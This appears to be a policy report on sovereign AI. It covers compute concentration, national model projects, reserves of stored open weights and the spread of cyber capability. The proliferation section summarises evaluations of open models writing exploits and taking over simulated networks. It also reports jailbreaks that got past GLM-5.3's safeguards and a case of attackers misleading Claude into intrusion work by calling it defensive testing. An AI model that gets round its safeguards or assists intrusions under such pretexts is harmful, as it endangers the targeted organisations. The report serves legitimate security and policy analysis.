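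Richardson and colleagues calculate from this that the US government may have some legal hold on about 76% of the world's computing power. They start with the 54% in the United States and add 48% of the remainder. The estimate is rough. They could see little of what China builds, which makes it too high, but they count every project without a known operator as outside American reach, which makes it too low. A legal hold is less than control, since the host country can pass its own laws and has the building, staff and power supply on its territory. In June 2026, though, the American order reached Anthropic's models on servers in Europe, and no host government stopped it.

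They also found that 12% of all projects had reported serious delays, cancellations or trouble finding customers. The rate was 18% in Japan, 25% in France and the Netherlands, and 27% in Ireland. Some of the gigafactories will probably be late too.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) counts a narrower group of projects, those with government backing and substantial public money. Its index grew from one project in January 2023 to 184 in 67 countries by mid-2026 (*Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View*, 2026). Governments started 41 of them in the first half of 2026, and 40% of the countries have only one project.

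In CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, last updated in August 2026, the ten largest spenders account for about 90% of disclosed investment, and the United Arab Emirates and Japan alone account for nearly two-thirds. These totals mix early announcements with money already spent, so they are a better guide to governments' intentions than to their capacity.

More than three-fifths of the infrastructure and model projects have a disclosed foreign partner, and four-fifths of those, or about half of all the projects, involve an American company. Nvidia supplies the chips for at least 45% of the infrastructure projects. The share with no disclosed foreign partner rose from 31% to 37% between April and August 2026, which may mean that governments are relying more on local companies. But a project with no foreign partner can still run on imported chips. CNAS finds it hard to imagine any sovereign computing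 project outside China being fully independent of American technology in the near future.

### The comparison with oil concessions

*The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) compares today's "sovereign" AI products with the oil concessions of the early twentieth century, in which Middle Eastern governments owned the oil but gave foreign companies exclusive rights to find and sell it. The Iraq Petroleum Company was Iraqi in little more than the location of its oil, and two British companies held almost 44% of the profits on the oil that went through its pipelines.

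Amazon plans to invest €7.8 billion in a "European Sovereign Cloud" that keeps customers' data inside the EU, but American law can still require an American provider to hand over data. France's digital minister has called such offers "sovereignty-washing".

Yew and colleagues draw a second parallel with oil, this time about skills. Oil companies trained local workers to operate the machines but did the engineering and research elsewhere, so producing countries still needed foreign experts after nationalising their oil. Nvidia has trained more than 100,000 developers in India, largely on its own tools. Developers can use its NeMo software for free, but running what they build in a commercial service requires a licence that starts at $4,500 per chip a year. At that price, a gigafactory with 100,000 chips would owe $450 million a year, a tenth of what the chips cost. They suggest that governments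 check whether local institutions can host and change a model without the seller's help, which would be a useful condition for any subsidy.

Yew and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison is limited mainly because oil companies came to take a resource out of the country, while AI companies bring one in. Oil also has a fixed location, but a company can build a data centre in any country with enough power.

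Oil fields last much longer than AI chips, which matters to a government thinking about a cut-off. When producing countries nationalised their oil in the 1970s, they gained fields that would produce for decades. A government that seized a foreign-owned data centre would get chips that fall behind the frontier in about four years, with no new deliveries and perhaps no models to run on them. Seizing oil did not always work either. After Iran nationalised its industry in 1951, the British company organised a boycott, and exports almost stopped. A country that depends on imports for its data centres would be in a weaker position than Iran was, because it would also lose its supplier of new chips.

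### What control costs users

Governments pay for domestic capacity with taxes, or make users pay for it through rules on what they may buy. Leicht argues that a country that wanted to run all its AI at home would probably have to do one of these permanently, because data centres cost more to run in most rich countries than in the United States or the Gulf.

Suppose domestic AI costs 20% more than the foreign service, which over a year adds the price of 73 days of foreign service. If the domestic service prevents one 18-day interruption a year, like the one in June, the higher price is worth paying only if each lost day would cost the customer at least about four times the daily price of the foreign service. If such an interruption happens once in five years, each lost day must cost at least about 20 times the daily price. A hospital or a grid operator might lose that much, but an office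 that uses AI to draft letters will not, because it can use a slightly older model.

Domestic capacity also protects customers only if the domestic data centre keeps working. A customer who pays extra for local chips but runs a closed American model on them is protected against a broken cable or a foreign data centre that gives priority to its own users, but not against a US government order cutting off access to the model.

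Users can lose more from a worse product than from a higher price. Leicht complains that French civil servants must start meetings on an official video service that does not work properly, then switch to a phone call. He thinks the same policy would do far more harm in AI, because companies and public services would fall behind competitors with better models. Officials who have put hundreds of millions into a national champion also find it hard to admit that it is failing. He would give domestic developers modest support that does not discriminate against imports.

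METI's concern about losing cloud engineers is the best argument for spending more than the insurance is worth. A country whose last cloud company has closed cannot rebuild it during a crisis, and a few skilled operators would be useful even if all their chips were imported. This justifies keeping some domestic companies in business, but not making everyone buy from them.

Sakura's route into the Japanese government's cloud gave a domestic supplier access to public customers at little cost to users. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* recommends that middle powers such as Europe and Japan do this together through binding, reciprocal purchasing agreements, so that a supplier in one country can count on public customers in the others. Each company would then have a larger market than its own government could provide, but a Japanese ministry would sometimes pay for a European service it would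 not have chosen.

Other advisers would put less money into facilities and more into bargaining power. Chatham House suggests that countries invest in one or two specialist strengths and trade them for guaranteed long-term access to advanced models or computing power. In *EU's AI Sovereignty Between Mythos and GLM 5.2*, Barczentewicz argues that the EU should make its dependence on the United States mutual and use smaller models wherever they are good enough. Smaller models need fewer chips, so the capacity Japan and Europe are already paying for would support much more use.

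## National models and stored weights as a reserve

A domestic data centre protects a hospital or a ministry from a cut-off only if it has a model that no foreign government can withdraw. A country can train such a model itself or adapt one that a foreign developer has published. Keeping an unchanged copy of a published model is much cheaper. South Korea, Switzerland and Britain have built national models on very different budgets.

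### South Korea's competition

South Korea's science ministry launched a contest in June 2025 to develop a domestic foundation model, a general-purpose model that others can adapt to particular jobs. The target was at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading models. The ministry lends each team Nvidia chips and drops the weakest teams after each round. LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage remain, and the ministry expects to choose two finalists in February 2027, according to *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026).

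Each team gets about 1,000 Nvidia B200 accelerators for the second half of 2026. The ministry values each team's share at 40 billion won, according to 안 (2026) in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침"*. That is about $30 million at 1,350 won to the dollar, or about $6.80 per chip-hour.

SK Telecom's *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) gives the most useful figures on training. The model has 688 billion parameters, or weights, but only 33 billion are used for each token, which makes it cheaper to run. The company planned for the main training run to take about 70 days on 512 B200s, which would cost about $6 million at the ministry's rate, excluding staff, data and failed experiments.

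SK Telecom's previous model, A.X K1, trained for about 75 days on 1,024 of Nvidia's older H200 chips, according to the *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026). Training the newer model took a similar amount of processing power. The newer model scored 32 percentage points higher on average across 14 benchmarks, as 안 and 서 (2026) report in *'국가대표 AI' 2차 관문 넘은 LG·SKT·업스테이지 "실사용·기술 경쟁력 높일 것"*, so most of the gain probably came from better data and methods. SK Telecom produced some of the new training text with stronger open models, so a country that trains from scratch may still rely on other developers' published models.

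Upstage, a start-up, built a smaller model with 250 billion parameters. Upstage's *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) lists it as having the highest average on Korean benchmarks of all the models compared, including the cheaper versions of closed commercial ones. It also roughly matches DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model more than six times its size, on a test of Korean office work that Upstage designed. Foreign models split the same Korean text into 1.2 to 1.9 times as many tokens, so a Korean ministry would pay more to run an equally good foreign model.

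But these models are far from the frontier. *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* (Lee, 2026) reports that Upstage's model scored 37, SK Telecom's 35 and LG's 31 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks. Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 65 by November, according to *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* (Artificial Analysis, November 2026), so a model would have needed about 62 to meet the 95% target.

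A fourth team's model, from the start-up Motif, scored 47, the highest of any from outside the United States and China. The ministry eliminated the team in August because experts and users, who awarded 60 of the 100 points, rated the model lower for practical use. Motif objected. Judging usability makes sense if the aim is a model that hospitals and ministries can fall back on, but the official target was about performance. *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (Nam, 2026) reports that the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, himself said the evaluation system was behind global standards.

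Upstage's model already runs in the web portal Daum, and SK Telecom uses its own in commercial services. The government plans to spend 250 billion won ($185 million) in 2027 on chatbots and AI agents for the whole population, using Korean models. Officials expect to rent about 2,000 B200 GPUs for this and to serve 10 million people a day (서, 2026, *과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조*).

### Korea's second, much larger project

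After Anthropic previewed Mythos in April 2026, the ministry decided that the contest alone was not enough. *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026) describes a separate project in which the government would invest 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) and private investors would have to match it. Most of the public money would buy 10,000 Nvidia Vera Rubin chips, and 800 billion won would pay for training data. On 2 December the National Assembly passed a budget with 4.6 trillion won for a top-tier model, according to *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부…업계 "국산 AI 구매·활용도 중요"* (김, 2026).

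The vice minister in charge, Ryu Je-myung, told reporters that matching the big American companies would be unrealistic and that the goal was to come close to China's best open models (안, *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진*, 2026). If the project succeeds, Korea will have spent billions on a model about as good as ones it could have downloaded for free. That can still be worthwhile, because a country able to train such a model does not depend on Chinese companies to keep publishing theirs, but it would be a very expensive way to protect against an American cut-off alone.

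### Switzerland's Apertus and a British model for Welsh

Switzerland released the language model Apertus in September 2025. Two technical universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, built it with the national supercomputing centre. It has versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, trained from scratch on 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,000 languages. The team published the weights, the training code and a full account of the data. They estimated that training the larger version would take about 90 days on 4,096 of Nvidia's GH200 chips if the run went smoothly. At $2.50 per chip per hour, the rent assumed earlier for an H100, that would cost about $22 million.

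Apertus probably cost more to train than A.X K2, although it has only a tenth as many parameters. It was trained with slower chips and nearly twice as much text, and it uses all 70 billion parameters for every token. When it came out, it performed about as well as models Meta had published the year before.

Apertus has still been useful to the Canton of Ticino, which adapted it to translate confidential documents. CNAS reports that the adapted model does this better than Meta's Llama Scout, a larger open model. Ticino could also have run Llama on its own machines, so keeping the documents private did not require a Swiss model. The added benefit of Apertus is that anyone can check what went into it.

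Britain has put more money into a computer than into models. Isambard-AI in Bristol has 5,448 GH200 chips and cost the government about £225 million. UK-LLM, a project led by University College London, has used several hundred of those chips to adapt two open Nvidia models, with 49 billion and 9 billion parameters, to reason in Welsh as well as English. About 850,000 people in Wales speak Welsh, too few for a commercial developer to give the language much attention. The project used other open models to translate more than 30 million training examples. The team wants to offer public services such as health advice in both languages, and hopes to extend the project to Cornish, Irish and Scottish Gaelic.

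| | A.X K2, South Korea | Apertus, Switzerland | UK-LLM, Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 688 billion | 70 billion | 49 billion |
| Starting point | From scratch | From scratch | Nvidia's open model |
| Chips for the main run | 512 B200s for 70 days | 4,096 GH200s for 90 days | Several hundred GH200s |
| Rough cost of that run | $6 million | $22 million | Probably under $1 million |
| Main uses | Commercial services, Korean-language work | Confidential translation, research | Public services in Welsh |

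The British cost estimate is based on 300 chips running for a month. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that adapting an open model to a national language or field usually costs under $10 million.

### What most national projects build on

Adapting a foreign model is more common than training one from scratch. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* (2026), by Pablo Chavez, uses CNAS's index of government-backed AI projects, which he helped compile. As of January 2026, the index included 50 language model projects, 40 of which disclosed how they were built. Of those 40, 17 trained a model from scratch, 19 adapted an existing open model and four did both.

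Some of the 23 projects that adapted an existing model listed more than one starting point, for a total of 36. Meta's Llama accounted for 14, France's Mistral for seven, Google's Gemma for six, Alibaba's Qwen for five and OpenAI's speech recognition model Whisper for three. Saudi Arabia, Indonesia, Taiwan and Greece all have national models built on Llama.

By the middle of 2026, Llama was still the most common base model, and three-fifths of the foreign base models were American. Projects in six countries now use Chinese models: Qwen in Egypt, Singapore, Thailand, Uganda and the United Arab Emirates, and a model from 01.AI in Kazakhstan. About 40% of projects now train a model from scratch, the highest share so far, but two-thirds of those models have fewer than 70 billion parameters.

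Projects that have already downloaded Llama can keep their copies, but they may not get the next version. Meta's AI chief said its newer model Muse Spark was not suitable for open release in its current form, citing safety reviews. Alibaba launched its flagship Qwen4-Max in November 2026 without publishing the weights (Bloomberg, *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals*, November 2026). National projects depend more on a few companies continuing to give away good models than on access to a foreign service.

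### Keeping a copy of Kimi K3

Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to keep lawfully obtained weights and the capacity to run them, rather than rely on a download site staying available. Their advice follows a dispute in July 2026 over reports that the United States might restrict access to Chinese open models. A group of 179 start-up founders and companies objected, and two days later Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others did too. The founders argued that officials should treat a service run from China differently from published weights that users run on their own machines. If Washington rejects that distinction, American download sites and cloud companies could drop the Chinese models. Countries that had relied on getting them there would then lose both American and Chinese models because of one government's decision.

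Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, is a good test of the idea because it is one of the largest models anyone has published, with 2.8 trillion parameters. The size of the file depends on how many bits store each parameter:

size in bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

The model takes up 2.8 terabytes at 8 bits and 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits, so either version fits on a single portable drive. Lower precision can make answers worse, although the loss can be small. SK Telecom designed A.X K2 to stay within one point of its 8-bit accuracy at 4 bits. A government should store the model exactly as published, since it can compress the file later but cannot restore discarded detail.

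A reserve also needs the software to run the model, a licence that covers the planned use, and someone who has tried loading the model. Among the 50 projects Chavez examined, 11 publish weights with restrictions such as a ban on commercial use, which can matter to a hospital or a bank. Even in normal times, a company can change a model it hosts, whereas users can run the same open weights indefinitely, as *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (2026) points out. A ministry that has tested its stored copy therefore knows how it will behave in an emergency.

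The hardware is the expensive part. While a model runs, its weights have to fit in the accelerators' memory. A B200 has 192 gigabytes, so Kimi K3 needs at least 15 of them at 8 bits or eight at 4 bits, with almost no room left for users' conversations. Moonshot advises using 64 or more accelerators. At 8 bits, the weights would fill less than a quarter of the 12.3 terabytes of memory in 64 B200s.

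The Korean plan to serve 10 million people a day with 2,000 B200s gives a starting point for estimating how many users such a system could handle:

| Assumption | Daily users on 64 accelerators |
|---|---|
| Korean ministry's rate of 5,000 users per B200 | 320,000 |
| Kimi K3 needs four times the computing per answer, because it has four times A.X K2's parameters | 80,000 |
| Office workers use it ten times as much as the average chatbot user | 8,000 |

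One system could therefore serve a large ministry, or ten firms with 800 employees each. The last two factors are guesses, and either could be two or three times too high or too low. Programmers who run several AI agents all day use far more tokens than other staff, so a system serving only them might support a few hundred people. In an emergency, a government could cover many more ministries by limiting access to essential staff.

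At the Korean rental rate, 64 accelerators cost about $3.8 million a year, or $475 for each of the 8,000 workers, which is close to the price of an ordinary company AI subscription. Serving 500,000 civil servants, roughly Britain's number, would take 63 systems with about 4,000 accelerators and cost $240 million a year. Isambard-AI has more chips, though they are older and slower. As with the shared American reserve, researchers could use the government's systems until a cut-off, because the model takes only minutes or hours to load.

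### How a stored model ages

A stored model starts out behind the best closed models, and estimates of the gap vary. In late 2025, Epoch AI put the average gap between open and closed models at about three months. In January 2026, it found that Chinese models, which include most of the leading open ones, had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. In May 2026, Leicht estimated the gap at six to nine months.

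Part of the difference comes from what is being compared, because open models can do well on popular benchmarks while remaining weaker on long, difficult tasks. Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3 on cyberattacks in July 2026, in work summarised by Woodward and Rogoyski. On a simulated company network that took 32 steps to take over fully, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the leading American models reached 28.5. Kimi K3 finished once in ten attempts, compared with six or seven times for the strongest closed models. In a test with 41 recent flaws in browser software, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, while the best closed models did so on about 20. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so an ordinary customer would not have got those results.

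The gap then grows by a month for every month the government keeps the same file. As long as developers keep releasing new open models, replacing it costs almost nothing. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, a little over three months after those of K3. By 3 December, K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models on an index from Artificial Analysis, according to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* by the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka (December 2026). A government that stored K3 in July and had not replaced it since would already have an outdated reserve. Someone should be responsible for replacing the file every few months, much as a grain authority rotates its stock, but without the losses.

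If the supply of open models stopped, a country would have to train its own replacements. How far behind it would be depends on how fast the cost of training frontier models rises and how fast the cost of matching older ones falls. The cost of the final training run for a frontier model has grown by a factor of about 3.5 a year since 2020, so a single run may cost more than $1 billion by 2027. Meanwhile, better methods halve the computing needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months, which cuts the cost by a factor of 2.8 a year. Computation per dollar doubles every 2.5 years, which cuts it by another factor of 1.3. Together, these improvements make an old capability about 3.7 times cheaper to match each year.

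A model from a year ago was therefore 3.5 times cheaper to train than today's best, and is now another 3.7 times cheaper to copy. Each year of delay cuts the price by a factor of about 13:

| Budget compared with a frontier training run | How far behind the country would be |
|---|---|
| One-half | 3 months |
| One-tenth | 11 months |
| One-fiftieth | 18 months |
| One-hundredth | 22 months |

By this estimate, a country that spent the same amount every year would fall about six months further behind each year. To keep the gap constant, it would have to multiply its budget by 3.5 every year, which no government can do for long.

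The main training run for SK Telecom's A.X K2 cost about $6 million, while Woodward and Rogoyski put the cost of a 2026 frontier training programme in the hundreds of millions. These figures imply that A.X K2 should be a year and a half to two years behind. The calculation probably makes catching up look too easy, because it assumes that better methods become public quickly, and the leading companies now keep many of theirs secret. But it also ignores what national developers learn from published models, which shortens the gap as long as good ones are available.

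Skilled staff matter more to a national model program than funding. A team that trains one model a year for $30 million can't reach the frontier, but it can produce a useful model if foreign companies stop publishing weights. A country without such a team would need years to build one.

### Is a trailing model enough?

Bae, the Korean minister, says that industry does not always need a giant frontier model and should choose AI for each field by cost, speed, security and specialisation. The uses described so far, such as translation and public chatbots, support this view. Woodward and Rogoyski think that even much of cyber defence, including sorting security alerts and deciding which flaws to fix first, does not need the best model.

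Lee Seong-yeob, a professor at Korea University, expects companies and public bodies to switch to Korea's frontier model if it succeeds, because he doubts that anyone will choose a weaker model once a better one exists. He asks whether the original contest is still worth continuing. Korean academic Ko Byung-chul wants the government to be the first customer for domestic AI services, so that their developers can build a track record and win other customers. Ko's proposal would keep the developers in business, but Lee's objection would still apply to customers who are free to choose.

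The two sides are partly talking about different situations. Lee is probably right about which models people will pick in normal times, when they can use any of them. But a reserve only has to be better than having nothing during a cut-off, and Kimi K3 or Solar Open 2 is a good fallback for most offices even if few people would choose it in normal times.

A trailing model is much less adequate when its user is competing against people with better ones. A bank's security team may face attackers with a newer model. A software company whose competitors have better models will lose customers, though that would take longer than the 18 days that Fable was unavailable. Woodward and Rogoyski call a trailing capability "a floor, not parity", and the tests of Kimi K3 support this. An attacker whose model can take over a network in six or seven attempts out of ten has a real advantage over a defender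 whose model succeeds in one.

Even so, attacks so far have mostly exploited familiar weaknesses such as unpatched software and default passwords, which an older model can help find. Security teams can also use the best available model to check their most important software before access is cut off, so the stored model would only need to check code written after that.

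## Effects on the spread of frontier capability

The open models that make a good fallback for a hospital are just as available to criminals and hostile states. A government that pays for another model, or hosts a foreign company's, may add to this risk. How much it adds depends on what attackers can already get without it. Security researchers measured that repeatedly in the second half of 2026, but they mostly tested hacking, so much less is known about other dangers, such as help with biological weapons.

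### What attackers can already download

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 just before Moonshot published the model's weights. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers two tests. The first, ExploitBench, contains 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, the model tries to write an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to attack a computer. It starts by crashing the browser and works towards being able to run any program on the victim's computer.

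In the second test, the model attacks a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours in total. Each attempt ends after 100 million tokens.

| | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2, the best open model in June | Best American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76% on average |
| Flaws that gave full control | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
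| Average step reached in the network | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |
| Complete takeovers of the network | 1 in 10 attempts | Not reported | 6 or 7 in 10 attempts |

*China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) is the source for the American average on ExploitBench. Kimi K3 could score 32% without ever gaining full control because the benchmark also gives credit for earlier stages.

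Because of the way Kimi K3 was hosted, the testers could run only a few of their usual tests, so its overall rating rests on ExploitBench alone and is less certain than other models' ratings. They also noted that the simulated network had no defenders, did not penalise a model for setting off alarms, and contained a deliberately built way in, and that Kimi K3 started with access to the network. The result therefore shows that Kimi K3 can take over a small, badly defended company once it is inside.

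Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attacking. The testers switched off Claude's filters, which an ordinary criminal cannot do, so Kimi K3 may be more useful to such a criminal than a much stronger closed model.

UK AISI published a broader comparison that summer, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It found that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro hacked about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. The two open models were also cheaper to use. An attempt on the simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro.

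### GLM-5.3 catches up with Mythos Preview

Kimi K3 was the strongest open model for hacking for only a few weeks. In August, the Chinese company Z.ai, also called Zhipu AI, released GLM-5.3. In September, CAISI called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model, and Anthropic published its own tests at the end of the month.

Anthropic ran ExploitBench ten times on each flaw. Vonk (2026) reports in *Open weights, no brakes* that GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of the 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from the public in April. The best American models in the July tests did far better than either, so GLM-5.3 had caught up with the closed models of the spring but not those of the summer.

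In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) also found that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. Vonk puts the cost of removing them altogether at about $1,200.

Anthropic sells closed models and gains if governments worry about open ones, but others with less at stake also found a large improvement. The security firm Irregular reported that GLM-5.3 completed three of the firm's 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the most of any open model it had tested, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Japan's AI safety institute found that the model was more than twice as good at writing exploits as its predecessor, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Epoch AI places GLM-5.3 six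 to seven months behind the best closed models in hacking (Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*).

The most worrying experiment used flaws that Mozilla had already fixed in its Firefox browser, which has about 200 million users. Mozilla publishes the code of its security fixes before users receive the update. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) had GLM-5.3 work backwards from the fixes to the flaws. For about $1,000 of compute, the model built working attacks on six recent Firefox releases. A victim could lose files and saved passwords just by loading a web page.

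### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot tried to limit the danger in its next model. It had not set out to teach the model to hack, but found that its hacking ability grew as training continued. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains that Moonshot traced the growth to security material in the general data used midway through training and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, where a model practises and is rewarded for success. Moonshot removed both before publishing the weights and kept the general programming tasks.

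It then compared the released model with a version trained on the full data. The test used recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel. Each model got the source code and a short hint, and had three tries to gain full control.

| Model | Share of flaws exploited |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro trained on the full data | 90.5% |
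| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |

*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that removing data to limit the model's hacking ability prevented only about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3. A developer that wants a good programming model will therefore probably get a capable hacker with it. Moonshot said it only wanted to keep an open model from pushing hacking ability beyond what closed models already offered, and that K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months.

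Attackers can therefore already download models that hack about as well as the best closed models did half a year ago. A government policy adds to proliferation if it makes stronger models available, or keeps strong models available when they would otherwise disappear.

### More developers and more published models

By that test, today's national models add very little. An attacker would get more from GLM-5.3 than from Switzerland's Apertus or any of the three models left in South Korea's contest.

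South Korea's second project, which aims to nearly match China's best open models, could matter more. Moonshot's experience suggests that such a model would be good at hacking even if nobody intended it. Governments that fund a model for local companies to build on also have a good reason to publish the weights.

Publishing national models would still add little to the spread of capability while Chinese companies keep releasing models of similar strength. But they may stop, as Alibaba did with Qwen4-Max. If Beijing or the companies decided that open release had become too dangerous, a subsidised Korean or European model could become the strongest one anyone can download. Countries want national models partly to replace open releases if those end, but publishing the replacements would undo much of the safety benefit of ending them.

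Having more developers also makes it more likely that one of them will carelessly release a dangerous model, however careful the others are. This is a good reason to prefer fewer developers near the frontier, although that is already hard to achieve because so many Chinese developers publish strong models.

### One more frontier developer

The most ambitious proposal is for countries outside the United States and China to build a frontier model together. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, Oxford Martin School, 2025) argues that these countries otherwise have two bad options. If they rely on American or Chinese models, the suppliers can restrict service, withhold the best models or demand unfair terms. If they use less AI to avoid this, they fall behind economically and militarily.

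They think pooling existing and planned computers would probably be enough to produce a frontier model within a few years, though keeping up afterwards would take much more money. They also point out that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. That figure makes recruitment look easier than it is because it includes people who left years ago for American companies. Leicht's estimate of $500 billion is probably a better guide to the difficulty.

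A companion article, *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, compares training to writing a book and inference to printing copies. Member countries would share the cost of training, and each would then run the model on its own computers. This would protect every member from a cut-off, but it would also put a copy of the weights in every member country.

Suppose each site that holds the weights has a 2% chance a year of having them stolen by an outsider or a disloyal employee. Over five years, a single site has about a 10% chance of a theft, while ten equally secure sites have a 64% chance of at least one. The members could reduce the risk by running the model at two or three shared sites, but some of them would then depend on a foreign government for access again.

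Leaks have come from people who were allowed to have the weights. In February 2023 Meta gave its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted it online. In January 2024 an employee of one of Mistral's early customers leaked a version of a Mistral model. Neither model was dangerous, but a model that ten governments and their contractors share could leak the same way.

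The joint project might be more careful than a company about deliberately publishing its model, because several governments would have to agree. The blueprint also proposes that the project specialise in reliability, for customers who need to trust a model before they use it widely. A developer with public funding and no investors to satisfy could more easily delay a release until testing was finished.

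A well-funded group of allies could equally speed up the race. American companies already cite Chinese competition as a reason for moving quickly, and they would have another competitor to cite. The extra pressure would probably be small, because several American developers already compete at the frontier. The copies of the weights look like a bigger risk than the additional competitor.

### Theft and attack at data centres abroad

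Companies already run closed models in many countries, which requires keeping copies of the weights on servers there. The Trump administration dropped the Biden-era plan to require licenses for exporting the weights of the strongest closed models, and large projects such as the Abu Dhabi campus will probably increase the number of foreign sites that hold weights.

A developer can encrypt the weights so that only approved chips can read them, which makes them difficult to copy from a stolen disk. Encryption gives less protection against someone with long-term physical access to the machines. A host country's intelligence service may have that access, along with legal power over the staff. No theft of a frontier model from an overseas data centre is publicly known, but companies might not notice a theft or might not disclose it.

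A stolen model also loses value fairly quickly. If open models are six or seven months behind, a thief gains about that much time over anyone relying on them. That lead matters a great deal in a war or a large criminal campaign, but a country that stole one model would still need its own researchers and computers to build the next one and stay at the frontier.

Foreign data centres are also physical targets. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that data centres may increasingly attract adversaries who want to harm a rival. The Iranian strikes on data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain fit that description, since an attacker can damage an important American industry without hitting American soil. Such attacks destroy capacity without spreading capability, but they weaken the case for placing a large share of an ally's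 reserve in a region at war. They also mean that a host country may be harmed by a conflict between its supplier and a third party.

### Chips bought for inference and used for training

The same Nvidia accelerators can both train and run models, so a country that buys them for ordinary services could later use them to train a dangerous model. Japan's subsidised machines, for example, in principle have enough processing power to repeat DeepSeek's final training run for V3 in less than four days.

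In practice those machines belong to several companies in different places and have paying customers, while training needs chips close together with very fast links. A government could take over one large site instead, and many of Japan's subsidised customers are already training models with official encouragement. But these approaches lead to specialised or older models. Leicht estimates that a frontier model needs millions of newer chips, and nobody could quietly divert that many from hospitals and offices.

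A Chinese company that uses Huawei's chips to answer users' requests has more Nvidia chips left for training. Restrictions on how a particular chip may be used therefore achieve less than they seem to, because an importer can obey them and still do more training.

Determined developers may not need inference chips as a cover. In July the White House accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips, according to Constantin. An attacker who only wants to use an existing model also needs far less hardware than one who wants to train a model, so a national stockpile of chips makes little difference to someone who can attack Firefox with $1,000 of rented computing.

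### Whether reliable access discourages building

A guaranteed supply could reduce proliferation if countries that trusted it decided not to build their own models. The sponsors of the nuclear fuel reserves similarly hoped to dissuade countries from building enrichment plants, but they have had little success.

The evidence so far in AI comes from countries that lost access or feared losing it, not from countries with guaranteed access. South Korea's second project followed the restricted release of Mythos Preview. France's promise to spend more on its own AI industry and Leicht's cost estimate for a joint frontier model both came after the June withdrawal. These reactions suggest that unreliable access encourages countries to build their own AI, but they do not show that reliable access would stop them, because South Korea and France also want AI industries for economic reasons.

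A guarantee also gives more people access to the model, and some will misuse it. In September 2025 Anthropic discovered that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had been using Claude to attack about thirty organisations. Woodward and Rogoyski report that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work and that a few of the intrusions succeeded. The attackers had told the model it was doing defensive testing, but Anthropic could see what was happening because the model ran on Anthropic's servers. If the group had run an open model on its own machines, no developer could have noticed.

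Customers can also copy some of a model's skills by training on its answers. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* covers allegations that Moonshot did this, and suggests that it may explain why Kimi K3 was relatively weak at hacking. This is plausible because filters block many answers about attacks, so a developer copying the model can't train on them. Copying a model with good filters would then transfer its ordinary abilities more easily than its dangerous ones.

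### The case for wider access

Defenders also need strong models, and they were the first to use Mythos Preview. Fasano and colleagues report that the trusted partners found more than 10,000 flaws in important software before attackers had a comparable model. GLM-5.3 arrived about four months after Mythos Preview, so the partners had roughly that long to repair the flaws. Most of the partners were American, and banks and hospitals elsewhere had to rely on whatever they happened to check.

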